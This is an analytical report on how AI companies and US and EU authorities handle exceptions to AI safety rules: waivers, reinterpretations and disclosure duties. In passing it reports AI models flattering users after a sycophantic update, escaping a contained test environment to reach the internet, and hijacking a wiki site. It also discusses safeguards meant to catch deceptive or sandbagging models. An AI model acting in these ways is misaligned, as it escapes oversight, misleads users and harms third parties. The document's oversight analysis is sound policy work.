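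Microsoft at first denied the test. It changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and reporters asked questions, according to a letter that Senator Warren's office (2024) published.

Campbell's low estimate of the risk is open to dispute. In thezvi's view, the test had permanent effects, because "Sydney", the persona of the early Bing chatbot, entered the text that companies use to train later models. But Campbell's main point does not depend on the size of the risk. If a company skips a review when the stakes are low, its staff have less reason to expect it to carry out the review when the stakes are high.

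The directors had the power to intervene in the India launch, but nobody told them about it in time. They dismissed Altman in November 2023, and TechCrunch lists the launch among the warning signs behind that decision.

The directors may also have been misinformed about what the safety reviewers had approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. Hagey's account relies on what insiders told her. If they were right, the directors had no reason to ask about the other two enhancements.

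### The model that Murati sent for review

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified about a second model in a video deposition that the court saw on 6 May 2026. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No."

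The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department at the time, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing".

Press reports leave different impressions of what happened next. According to Peters's fuller report, Murati made sure, to be safe, that the model went through the board. On that account, OpenAI made no exception. Altman said the lawyers had allowed one, but Murati checked before anyone acted on it. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, wrote that Altman had falsely told Murati the lawyers would let the company "leapfrog over certain safety protocols", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that the model skipped its review.

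Murati's testimony is sworn, but it comes from one witness, who now runs a rival company. She was not a consistent opponent of Altman, though, since she publicly supported his return after the directors dismissed him. Her testimony is direct evidence that Altman and Kwon gave her different accounts, but weaker evidence of why the accounts differed, since Altman could have misunderstood his lawyers. She testified that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

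Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he misled people he worked with, and Altman eventually answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to The Mendocino Voice. The question was general, and his answer did not address the safety board. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported OpenAI's position that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor.

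Murati had only the chief executive's spoken word that the legal department thought no review was required. She was senior enough to call the head of that department and ask. A junior engineer would probably have believed the chief executive. A written waiver would have included the lawyers' reasons and a signature, which anyone who had to act on it could have checked.

### One week to test GPT-4o

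GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The framework called for human evaluators, including people with doctorates in biology, and for outside auditors if the risks looked high enough.

Three people familiar with the work told the Washington Post that OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush its tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and the testers then compressed the evaluations into one week.

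A member of OpenAI's preparedness team said that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

OpenAI had also prepared for the tight schedule. In April the preparedness team agreed a fallback with senior leaders, including Murati. If the tests revealed anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests and booked evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The fallback worked much like a compensating measure, and was sensible because it let the company keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed.

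But the fallback would help only if somebody noticed the alarming result. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have limited time to study them. The report mentions no minimum length for the tests or the review. OpenAI may therefore have completed every step in its framework while giving the reviewers too little time to do their job, in which case a register of exceptions would not have recorded the problem.

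A year later, OpenAI overruled some of its testers. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI wrote that May that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but that it released the update because the standard evaluations looked good and users who tried it liked it. The company admitted that this was the wrong call. It had no release test for sycophancy, so the testers' doubts did not count as a failed requirement, and nobody needed a waiver to set them aside.

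### When an interpretation does the work of a waiver

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework includes safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the High rating made these safeguards compulsory and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

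OpenAI's reply appears in Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The two readings lead to different conclusions from the same facts:

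| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When the safeguards are required | The model is High in cybersecurity | The model is High in cybersecurity and also has long-range autonomy |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex qualify? | Yes | No, because it lacked the autonomy |
| What the missing safeguards amount to | A departure from the framework | Nothing, because the requirement did not apply |

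A company can therefore release a model without the safeguards by interpreting its rules as not requiring them, just as it could by granting a waiver. For a waiver, it would have to admit that the model fell short, explain why release was still acceptable, and ideally say when the permission ended. An interpretation leaves no shortfall to explain. It also carries over to later models unless someone challenges it, whereas a waiver for GPT-5.3-Codex would have covered only that model.

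NASA projects can similarly mark a requirement "non-applicable", but they need an official's agreement and have to keep a record of it. OpenAI wrote the framework, interpreted it and built the model. Its Safety Advisory Group confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but the group is part of the company.

OpenAI's reading also made the decision depend on long-range autonomy. The company said it had no definitive way to assess this and relied on proxy tests, which measure something related, and on the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

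OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, but it applied that rating as a precaution, which brought in the cyber safeguards. It had no definitive test for autonomy either, but there it was less cautious and concluded that the model fell below the threshold. That conclusion removed the need for the misalignment safeguards, though the company may have had better evidence on autonomy than it published.

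OpenAI's reading is defensible. A deceptive model can probably do more damage if it can work alone for days, so it makes some sense to tie these safeguards to autonomy. OpenAI also explained its reading in the safety report released with the model, so critics could attack it within days. This was one of the better-handled cases in terms of how visible it was to outsiders.

OpenAI published its clarification with the model, and that timing counts against the company. A developer is less likely to be shaping a rule to fit a model if it clarifies the rule before it has a model the rule might apply to. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

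Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place, this time for models it used on a large scale inside the company. By then OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and reached the internet. The escape was a good reason to review the earlier judgement about what OpenAI's models could do on their own, although it does not prove that the February reading was wrong or that the disputed safeguards would have stopped the escape. A waiver with an end date would have forced the company to carry out that review.

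Companies also have a legal reason to keep their rules vague. Scott, in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*, cites a lawyer's warning that breaking a very specific promise can give grounds for a claim of deceptive marketing. A vague rule reduces that risk and gives the company more room to decide later that the rule does not apply.

### Two frameworks and a missing assessment

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet California's new AI safety law. In it, the company said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence; harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control, meaning that people could no longer control the AI system.

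The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had not done this for any of its next three major releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). These were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their safety reports had no sections on the four categories and did not mention the tiers.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fitted the regulations. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level.

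That reply is more convincing on cybersecurity than on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control, so following it would leave that step undone. The gap resembles the one at Marshall, where two records of the same booster joint conflicted. Someone who checked OpenAI's releases against the older framework could find everything in order and miss what the newer one required.

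This is an outside allegation, and OpenAI could have assigned the tiers privately. Even then, it would have missed a step if the Midas Project is right that the company had promised to publish the results. Outsiders cannot tell from the safety reports whether OpenAI skipped the assessment, did it without publishing the results, or decided that the newer document did not require it.

### Anthropic's own list

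Anthropic has published some of its departures itself. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. When the company revised it in October 2024, it reviewed how well it had followed the first version and listed where it had fallen short. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces the list:

- Anthropic finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
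- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability.
- In one area, Anthropic had not explicitly designed the evaluations to provide the safety margin that the policy required for models scaled up sixfold.

Anthropic judged that these gaps posed minimal risk and used them to revise the policy. For the three-day delay, that is easy to accept.

The missing techniques could matter more. One was "best-of-N", in which testers let a model try a task several times and keep its best answer. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in ten attempts on average. A single attempt will fail 90 per cent of the time, but ten independent attempts have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one success. A test without this technique can therefore make a model look less capable than it would be for an attacker who keeps trying. Anyone relying on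 the result needs to know which evaluations had the problem and how much the scores might have changed.

Anthropic compiled the list afterwards, so it resembles an audit more than a set of waivers. Nobody seems to have decided in advance that an evaluation could go ahead without best-of-N. The list is still valuable because outsiders could hardly have found most of these gaps on their own. Published dates might reveal a late evaluation but usually not a missing test technique.

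Later versions of the policy changed what counts as a departure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that version 3 moved many of the company's aims into a public "Frontier Safety Roadmap". Anthropic said that missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but that they were not hard commitments. It can therefore miss one without breaking a requirement or needing an exception.

The company can also replace its goals. On 2 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had launched some ambitious research projects as planned, and had replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the work. That was reasonable, since it had met the original goal. But a company could use the same procedure to drop a goal it was about to miss, and a reader would have to compare the old and new versions to notice. Anthropic makes such changes easier to notice by publishing dated notes on them,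 though there are many to follow. Version 3.2 of the policy appeared on 29 April, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect ten weeks later.

### What the risk reports reveal

Version 3 also committed Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months, assessing how much danger its models pose given their capabilities and safeguards. These reports are a better place to look for a growing problem than a list of missed deadlines. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model that it first gave to selected organisations, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. It said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

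The public versions of these reports are incomplete. Anthropic removed text from the Mythos Preview report where it thought publication would help people misuse AI or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. An internal team whose job is to challenge the report could read the removed text. In the first report under version 3, Anthropic withheld an entire appendix, including its title. An outsider cannot tell whether a removed passage describes an attack method or an unmet condition. There are good reasons to keep some security details secret, and the people who decide on a release may have seen the full text.

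Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events up to 15 July, according to the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). It included a model called "Model 2", which Anthropic used internally and had not released. On a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. The blogger saw several plausible good reasons for not releasing Model 2, and thought a month's delay in reporting had become long given the pace of AI progress.

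Model 2 shows that a developer can take on risk without releasing anything. Customers and outside researchers can test a public model against the company's claims, but for an internal model they depend almost entirely on what the company reports.

The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* alleges that the company failed to publish a discussion of the model's risks when its policy required one. The allegation depends on what counts as a "public deployment". The author thought Anthropic's best defence would be that the public deployment happened on 7 April, when 40 additional organisations received access, but rejected this as an arbitrary line. The author considers the natural boundary to be between use inside the company and any use outside it.

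The critic guessed that Anthropic might offer that defence, so it is poor evidence of how the company read its own rule. But the dispute has the same structure as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. If "public deployment" includes release to a small group of outside partners, the duty to publish begins when they get the model. If it means something wider, the company can share a powerful model with outsiders for a while without having to publish a discussion of its risks, and without making an exception.

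### Was Opus 4.6 an exception?

In August 2026 Anthropic faced criticism for keeping an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, in service despite a known weakness. Anthropic's usage rules forbid sexually explicit content, but the model produced it in response to all ten direct requests, according to Scott. A researcher reported the problem through the company's bug bounty programme and received only automated replies. Opus 4.6 still handled about 1.17 million requests on one day that month.

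Scott presents this as a decision to leave a flawed model running, but cites no Anthropic document that records such a decision. The replies were automated, so the report may never have reached anyone who could make that decision. If managers weighed the problem and accepted it, they should have recorded their reasons, but if nobody read the report, the company needed a better way to get it to managers.

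It is also unclear whether Anthropic broke a safety requirement. A usage rule tells customers what they may do with a model and is not necessarily a condition the model must meet before release. Explicit text is also very different from the catastrophic risks that the Responsible Scaling Policy covers. The evidence supports the narrower criticism that Anthropic's published rule misled customers about what the model would refuse. Customers who had built products on Opus 4.6 could have inherited the weakness without knowing it, much as a NASA project can inherit a waiver for a valve.

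### Why nobody can count the exceptions

No AI developer publishes a count of the exceptions it has made to its own safety steps. The known cases came to light in very different ways:

| Case | How outsiders learned of it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | A former employee spoke out, and a witness later described it in court | Sworn testimony, and an admission by Microsoft |
| GPT-4 Turbo's review | A magazine investigation, then a deposition | Sworn testimony that Altman misstated the lawyers' view |
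| GPT-4o's one-week tests | Insiders spoke anonymously to a newspaper | Insiders' allegation; OpenAI admitted that the timing was tight |
| GPT-4o's sycophantic update | Users noticed, and OpenAI then explained | Company admission |
| GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards | A watchdog compared the framework with the release | Outside allegation, which OpenAI disputes |
| OpenAI's missing risk tiers | A watchdog compared the framework with the safety reports | Outside allegation, which OpenAI disputes |
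| Anthropic's evaluation gaps | Anthropic reviewed its own compliance | Company admission |
| Mythos risk discussion | A critic compared the policy with the release dates | Outside allegation |
| Opus 4.6 | A researcher tested the model | Outside allegation |

OpenAI has the most entries in the table, but this is weak evidence that it makes more exceptions than other developers. Its former staff and directors testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, and no comparable trial has examined OpenAI's main rivals. xAI, the AI company Musk founded, does not appear in the table, yet Campbell agreed under cross-examination that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Developers that publish detailed rules also give critics more to check, and those that publish their own failures, as Anthropic did, add to their own entries in the table.

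In an August 2024 letter from Senator Warren's office, US legislators requested "a detailed accounting of all instances" in which OpenAI's products had bypassed safety protocols. They also asked which circumstances, if any, would allow a product to skip review, and who could veto a release or overrule a veto. With those answers, outsiders could have begun to tell authorised exceptions from breaches.

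Companies also control when bad news comes out. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI knew for months that its AI agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed this only after independent researchers had revealed it. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents. Unlike an incident that leaves traces on someone else's computers, a skipped review or a generous reading of a rule may leave no trace outside the company.

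The Columbia accident investigators could count the waivers on the shuttle's most critical items and work out how many of them NASA had neglected. An outsider doing the same for an AI developer would need to know how many requirements applied to a model, how many the model failed to meet, and how many others the company had decided did not apply. The last number would be the hardest to get, because a company that thinks a rule does not apply has little reason to record an exception to it.

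## Does a duty to report exceptions keep them visible?

An AI developer can usually choose whether to tell anyone about an exception, but US federal agencies have less choice. Since March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, has required them to report any waiver of its AI safeguards and publish the reasons.

Agencies have disclosed hardly any waivers. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that they listed about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025. In 110 cases, they decided that a use in a normally risky category did not need the safeguards. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the safeguards in April 2026 and described one waiver, for a tool that searches documents.

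### The federal waiver rule, step by step

OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, sets the current rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it and assess its likely impact, and someone who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, keep people in charge of it, offer appeals and invite feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do all this or stop using the system. Intelligence agencies are exempt.

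A waiver releases one system from one or more of these requirements:

1. The agency assesses the risks of that system in the setting where staff will use it.
2. The agency's chief AI officer concludes in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer consults colleagues but cannot delegate the decision to them.
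3. The officer enters the waiver in a central record and, within 30 days, sends OMB its scope, justification and evidence.
4. The agency publishes a summary with its reasons. An agency without any waivers must announce that instead.
5. The officer certifies every year that the waiver is still valid, reassesses it if conditions change significantly, and may revoke it at any time.

Each agency publishes an inventory of its AI uses, but some systems are too sensitive to include. For these, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to publish at least how many have waivers and how many requirements they waived for each. Agencies may not leave a system out of the inventory to avoid embarrassment.

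This is a better procedure than NASA had for the shuttle's waivers, but it has two weaknesses. A waiver has no end date, so an officer can renew it indefinitely. The officer who grants, renews and revokes waivers is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. NASA uses independent technical authorities to avoid this conflict.

### Two easier ways out

An agency can also avoid the safeguards without a waiver. OMB presumes that some uses, including biometric identification and decisions about federal jobs, are high-impact. But officials can make a "determination" that a particular system does not meet that definition, and then none of the safeguards apply. An agency can also avoid them by running the system as a small, short pilot.

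| | Waiver | Determination that a system is not high-impact | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | The agency may skip the named safeguards | The agency may skip all the safeguards | Safeguards apply only "where practicable" |
| Who decides | The chief AI officer | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | The chief AI officer |
| When OMB receives the reasons | Within 30 days | If it asks | No set time |
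| Later review | Every year, and after significant changes | Optional | The pilot must be of limited duration |
| What the public should see | A summary with reasons | A summary with reasons | An entry in the inventory |

A waiver therefore takes the most work, even though it may release a system from only one safeguard.

The gap was smaller under the previous memorandum, which Shalanda Young issued as OMB's director under President Biden. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-10, set nearly the same procedure for determinations and waivers. Only the chief AI officer could make a determination, which needed a documented risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a new certification every year. M-25-21 kept these conditions for waivers but dropped them for determinations. It also introduced the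 exemption for pilots.

OMB's new memorandum permits waivers on the same two grounds as the earlier one, but makes it easier to avoid needing a waiver. The wording therefore does not support the argument in *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) that waivers themselves became easier to justify.

Agencies are still supposed to publish a summary of every determination, but OMB's detailed reporting instructions set a deadline for publishing waivers and none for determinations. The instructions also require answers about testing, monitoring and appeals only for deployed systems that the agency itself considers high-impact, so officials can skip those questions once they decide a system is not high-impact.

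### What agencies had done by the deadline

The first signs came in the plans that agencies published in autumn 2025 to explain how they would follow M-25-21. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 of these plans. All but three covered waivers, but no agency reported approving one. Four confirmed that they had found no need for any. Most of the others described a procedure without disclosing whether they had used it, so they cannot be counted as having approved none.

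In April, FedScoop published the survey of 28 agencies in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. The waiver exempted from independent review a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that finds lessons from past work in documents. But the department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the requirement did not apply to it. The waiver may reflect careful record-keeping, but it is not evidence of how agencies decide on waivers for risky systems.

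Some agencies instead reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this for two deployed systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for an AI-powered records management system. The Department of Veterans Affairs kept 90 deployed systems in the high-impact category and filled in their safeguard information, but it retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage of development.

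Other agencies had gaps but no waivers to cover them. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed the independent review was incomplete and the monitoring procedures unfinished. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two high-impact systems. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact system did not yet meet every requirement. Under M-25-21, each agency should have met the requirement, waived it or stopped using the system.

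These gaps came to light because the inventory form has the same questions for every deployed high-impact system, so readers can spot a missing or unfinished safeguard without anyone admitting to an exception. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that some required information was missing for more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses. An agency may have a safeguard and fail to report it, so this figure does not measure how many systems were unsafe. But with so many gaps, it is hard to believe that agencies needed almost no waivers because they were meeting almost every requirement.

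### Were the new labels right?

The innocent explanation is convincing for Copilot. Most people use it to draft and summarise documents, and OMB considers such uses so ordinary that agencies may report them collectively. Whoever first classed Copilot as high-impact may have been too cautious. Over-classification is also a problem, because staff spend time assessing harmless tools that they could have spent on dangerous ones.

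The wider figures also suggest that agencies did not generally rush to escape the rules. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 (85 per cent) became high-impact under the new system and 32 did not. Another eight became high-impact without having been classed that way in 2024. The comparison leaves out systems that the researchers could not match by name, and some agencies changed labels again around the April deadline.

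The 32 downgrades include nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help the FBI assess threats. In more than half the cases, the agency's reason for the downgrade was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The definition in M-25-21 is broader because it covers AI that serves as "a principal basis", and a decision can have more than one.

Even with the correct wording, the test is hard to apply. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to tell whether a system is part of the decision-making process at all. High-impact systems often inform a person's decision, and an official can nearly always argue that the person's judgement was its real basis.

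The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used this argument often. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the department's January inventory contained 51 active high-impact systems and 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact but then ruled out. DHS thus ruled out nearly half of the 97, compared with about a fifth across the whole government. One of the systems it ruled out was ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that ELITE's output was only address data and not a principal basis for any significant decision. But an address can determine whose home officers visit, even if they decide for themselves whom to arrest.

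Froude (2026), an analyst at the campaigning legal group Democracy Forward, rejects DHS's reliance on human review as a fallacy in an opinion piece, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. Still, M-25-21 supports part of her case, because under it a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets government hiring policy, applied similar reasoning to recruitment. It advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026). The official must not only be involved but also independently review the supporting data and the reasoning before adopting the AI's work, so that the decision rests on that review.

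This is a sensible condition if officials meet it. If an AI tool ranks 500 applicants and an official reads only the top 20 files, the official has independently reviewed 20 people, but the AI has in effect rejected the other 480. By OPM's own reasoning, the tool should count as high-impact, but the agency may have dropped the monitoring that would reveal how officials were using it. As in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an interpretation can remove the need for a waiver, and this one could cover hiring tools across the government.

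### What later inventories showed

DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version and found changes in both directions:

- Customs and Border Protection decided that a mobile identity tool for travellers was not high-impact. It gave no reason and erased the safeguard information it had previously supplied.
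- DHS also downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud. It explained that staff used the database as an advanced search tool and that its output was not a principal basis for any decision.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. It deleted the safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress".
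- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact and added information about its safeguards.

The upgrade is evidence that DHS was not only looking for ways to avoid the safeguards. DHS recorded the visa database's downgrade better than the traveller tool's, because it gave a reason that critics can read and dispute. Someone who read only the July inventory would not learn that the agency had once thought the safeguards necessary for the traveller tool. Journalists noticed the change because they still had the January version.

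The licence-plate tool may have qualified as a pilot, but an agency that returns a working system to pilot status just after a compliance deadline should explain why. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights campaign group, told FedScoop that the decisions that most needed explaining were explained the least.

The inventory could also be badly out of date. The January version still listed an ICE translation tool used in immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but according to the updated version, the tool had already been in use since June 2025.

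An inspector general can question an agency's managers, whereas outsiders can only compare what agencies publish. At the Small Business Administration, the inspector general's staff looked at a pilot system that was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans and was missing from the agency's inventory. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that managers did not consider the system high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent, and that the inspector general disagreed. The agency had earlier reported no high-impact uses, and it had no process for identifying them.

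This is stronger evidence of a wrong label than the critics' comments on DHS, because the inspector general had spoken to the managers and had no programme to defend. But it is one case, and poor administration explains it at least as well as deliberate avoidance. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better way to identify high-impact uses.

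The evidence shows that agencies prefer determinations to waivers, but not that most determinations are wrong. The determination for Copilot was probably right, the one for the fraud system was probably wrong, and nobody outside DHS has enough information to judge the one for the traveller tool. Even a correct determination can hide a system's history if the agency deletes the old entry and publishes no reason.

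### A waiver for the prohibitions too

The Department of Homeland Security created a new kind of waiver in September 2026. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in its revised AI directive, even the outright prohibitions on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance. Bowman objected that the officer can grant these waivers without independent review, an end date, or notice to Congress or the public.

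The directive requires waivers to be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so the officer cannot use it to get around M-25-21. But OMB's publication rule covers waivers from the safeguards in M-25-21, and it is unclear whether DHS would have to tell anyone if it waived a prohibition that exists only in its own directive. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE already fall short of the administration's minimal transparency standards.

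### The European Union's two records

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also treats emergency exceptions separately from decisions that a rule does not apply. A high-risk system must normally pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before anyone sells or uses it. Article 46 lets a national authority authorise a system before this assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The authorisation is temporary, and the assessment must meanwhile continue.

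In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities may start using a system first and request authorisation during or after use. If the authorising authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. The authorising authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states of each authorisation, leaving out sensitive police data. If any of them objects within 15 days, the Commission can decide that the authorisation was unjustified. Outsiders therefore learn of the exception and have a way to reopen it, which few of the other arrangements provide. But Article 46 does not require anyone to inform the public.

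The Act's equivalent of a determination is in Article 6. Systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and education normally count as high-risk. However, a provider, usually the company that developed the system, can conclude that its own system does not, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment before putting the system on the market. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it must also register the system in an EU database, giving the ground for its conclusion and a short summary of its reasons. Entries are public except in areas such as policing and migration, where only the authorities can see them.

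The 2024 rule is stricter than American practice in one respect, because the company has to register before it sells the system. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. Providers would still have to document their assessments and show them to authorities on request. Anyone planning to use the public database should check the final text of the amending law, because without registration outsiders would have no list of the systems that companies had excused from the rules.

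### What AI developers have to disclose

Laws aimed at the largest AI developers expose changes to safety rules better than departures from them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and the other steps it took under the framework.

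The law has no procedure for waivers. A developer that skips a step in its framework breaks the law and can face a penalty of up to $1 million, but it has no specific duty to say so. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. An outsider might still notice that a step is missing from the published summary, as the Midas Project said it did with OpenAI's risk tiers. But the developer may redact its publications to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons.

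This gives a company good reason not to call anything an exception. Federal agencies can file waivers within the rules, but a Californian developer that announces a departure from its framework is admitting a violation. The developer is safer changing the framework beforehand or interpreting the requirement as not applying. It has to publish a material change, but an interpretation might never become public.

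New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols. They must also report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Incident reports are useful when something has gone wrong, but a developer could skip a test without causing an incident. California's incident reports have the same limit.

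The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with single departures more directly. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it must assess their frameworks at least once a year, and the assessment must cover any instances in which they did not follow the framework, with the reasons. This comes close to requiring them to keep a list of exceptions, but they do not have to publish the assessment. They must publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. When they update a framework, they must record what changed and why, and give the new version to the EU's AI Office.

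The companies' own promises are narrower than the EU code:

- In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic undertook to let staff report non-compliance anonymously and to keep its board informed of substantial cases. It promised the public a log of changes to the policy, but no list of departures. The list of shortfalls it published that month was therefore voluntary.
- In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection. It promised to acknowledge publicly any such adjustment. That promise does not extend to a rushed test or a skipped review.
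- In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google aimed to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A smaller departure would not meet that condition, and the public might not hear of a larger one.

### Which duties expose a single exception?

| Duty | What it brings to light | Who sees it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
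| M-25-21, waivers | Each waiver, with reasons | OMB and the public | An agency can decide that the safeguards do not apply |
| M-25-21, determinations | Each determination, with reasons | The public, and OMB on request | OMB set no deadline for publishing them |
| EU AI Act, emergency authorisations | Each authorisation | The Commission and member states | No public notice |
| EU AI Act, registration as adopted in 2024 | Each system that a provider judges not high-risk | The public, except in areas such as policing | The Commission proposed to abolish it |
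| California's Senate Bill 53 | Material changes to a framework, with reasons | The public | No specific duty to announce a departure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety protocols and incidents | The public sees the protocols; the state receives incident reports | A departure may cause no incident |
| EU code of practice | Departures from a framework, and changes to it | The developer records departures; the AI Office receives changes | No duty to publish the list of departures |

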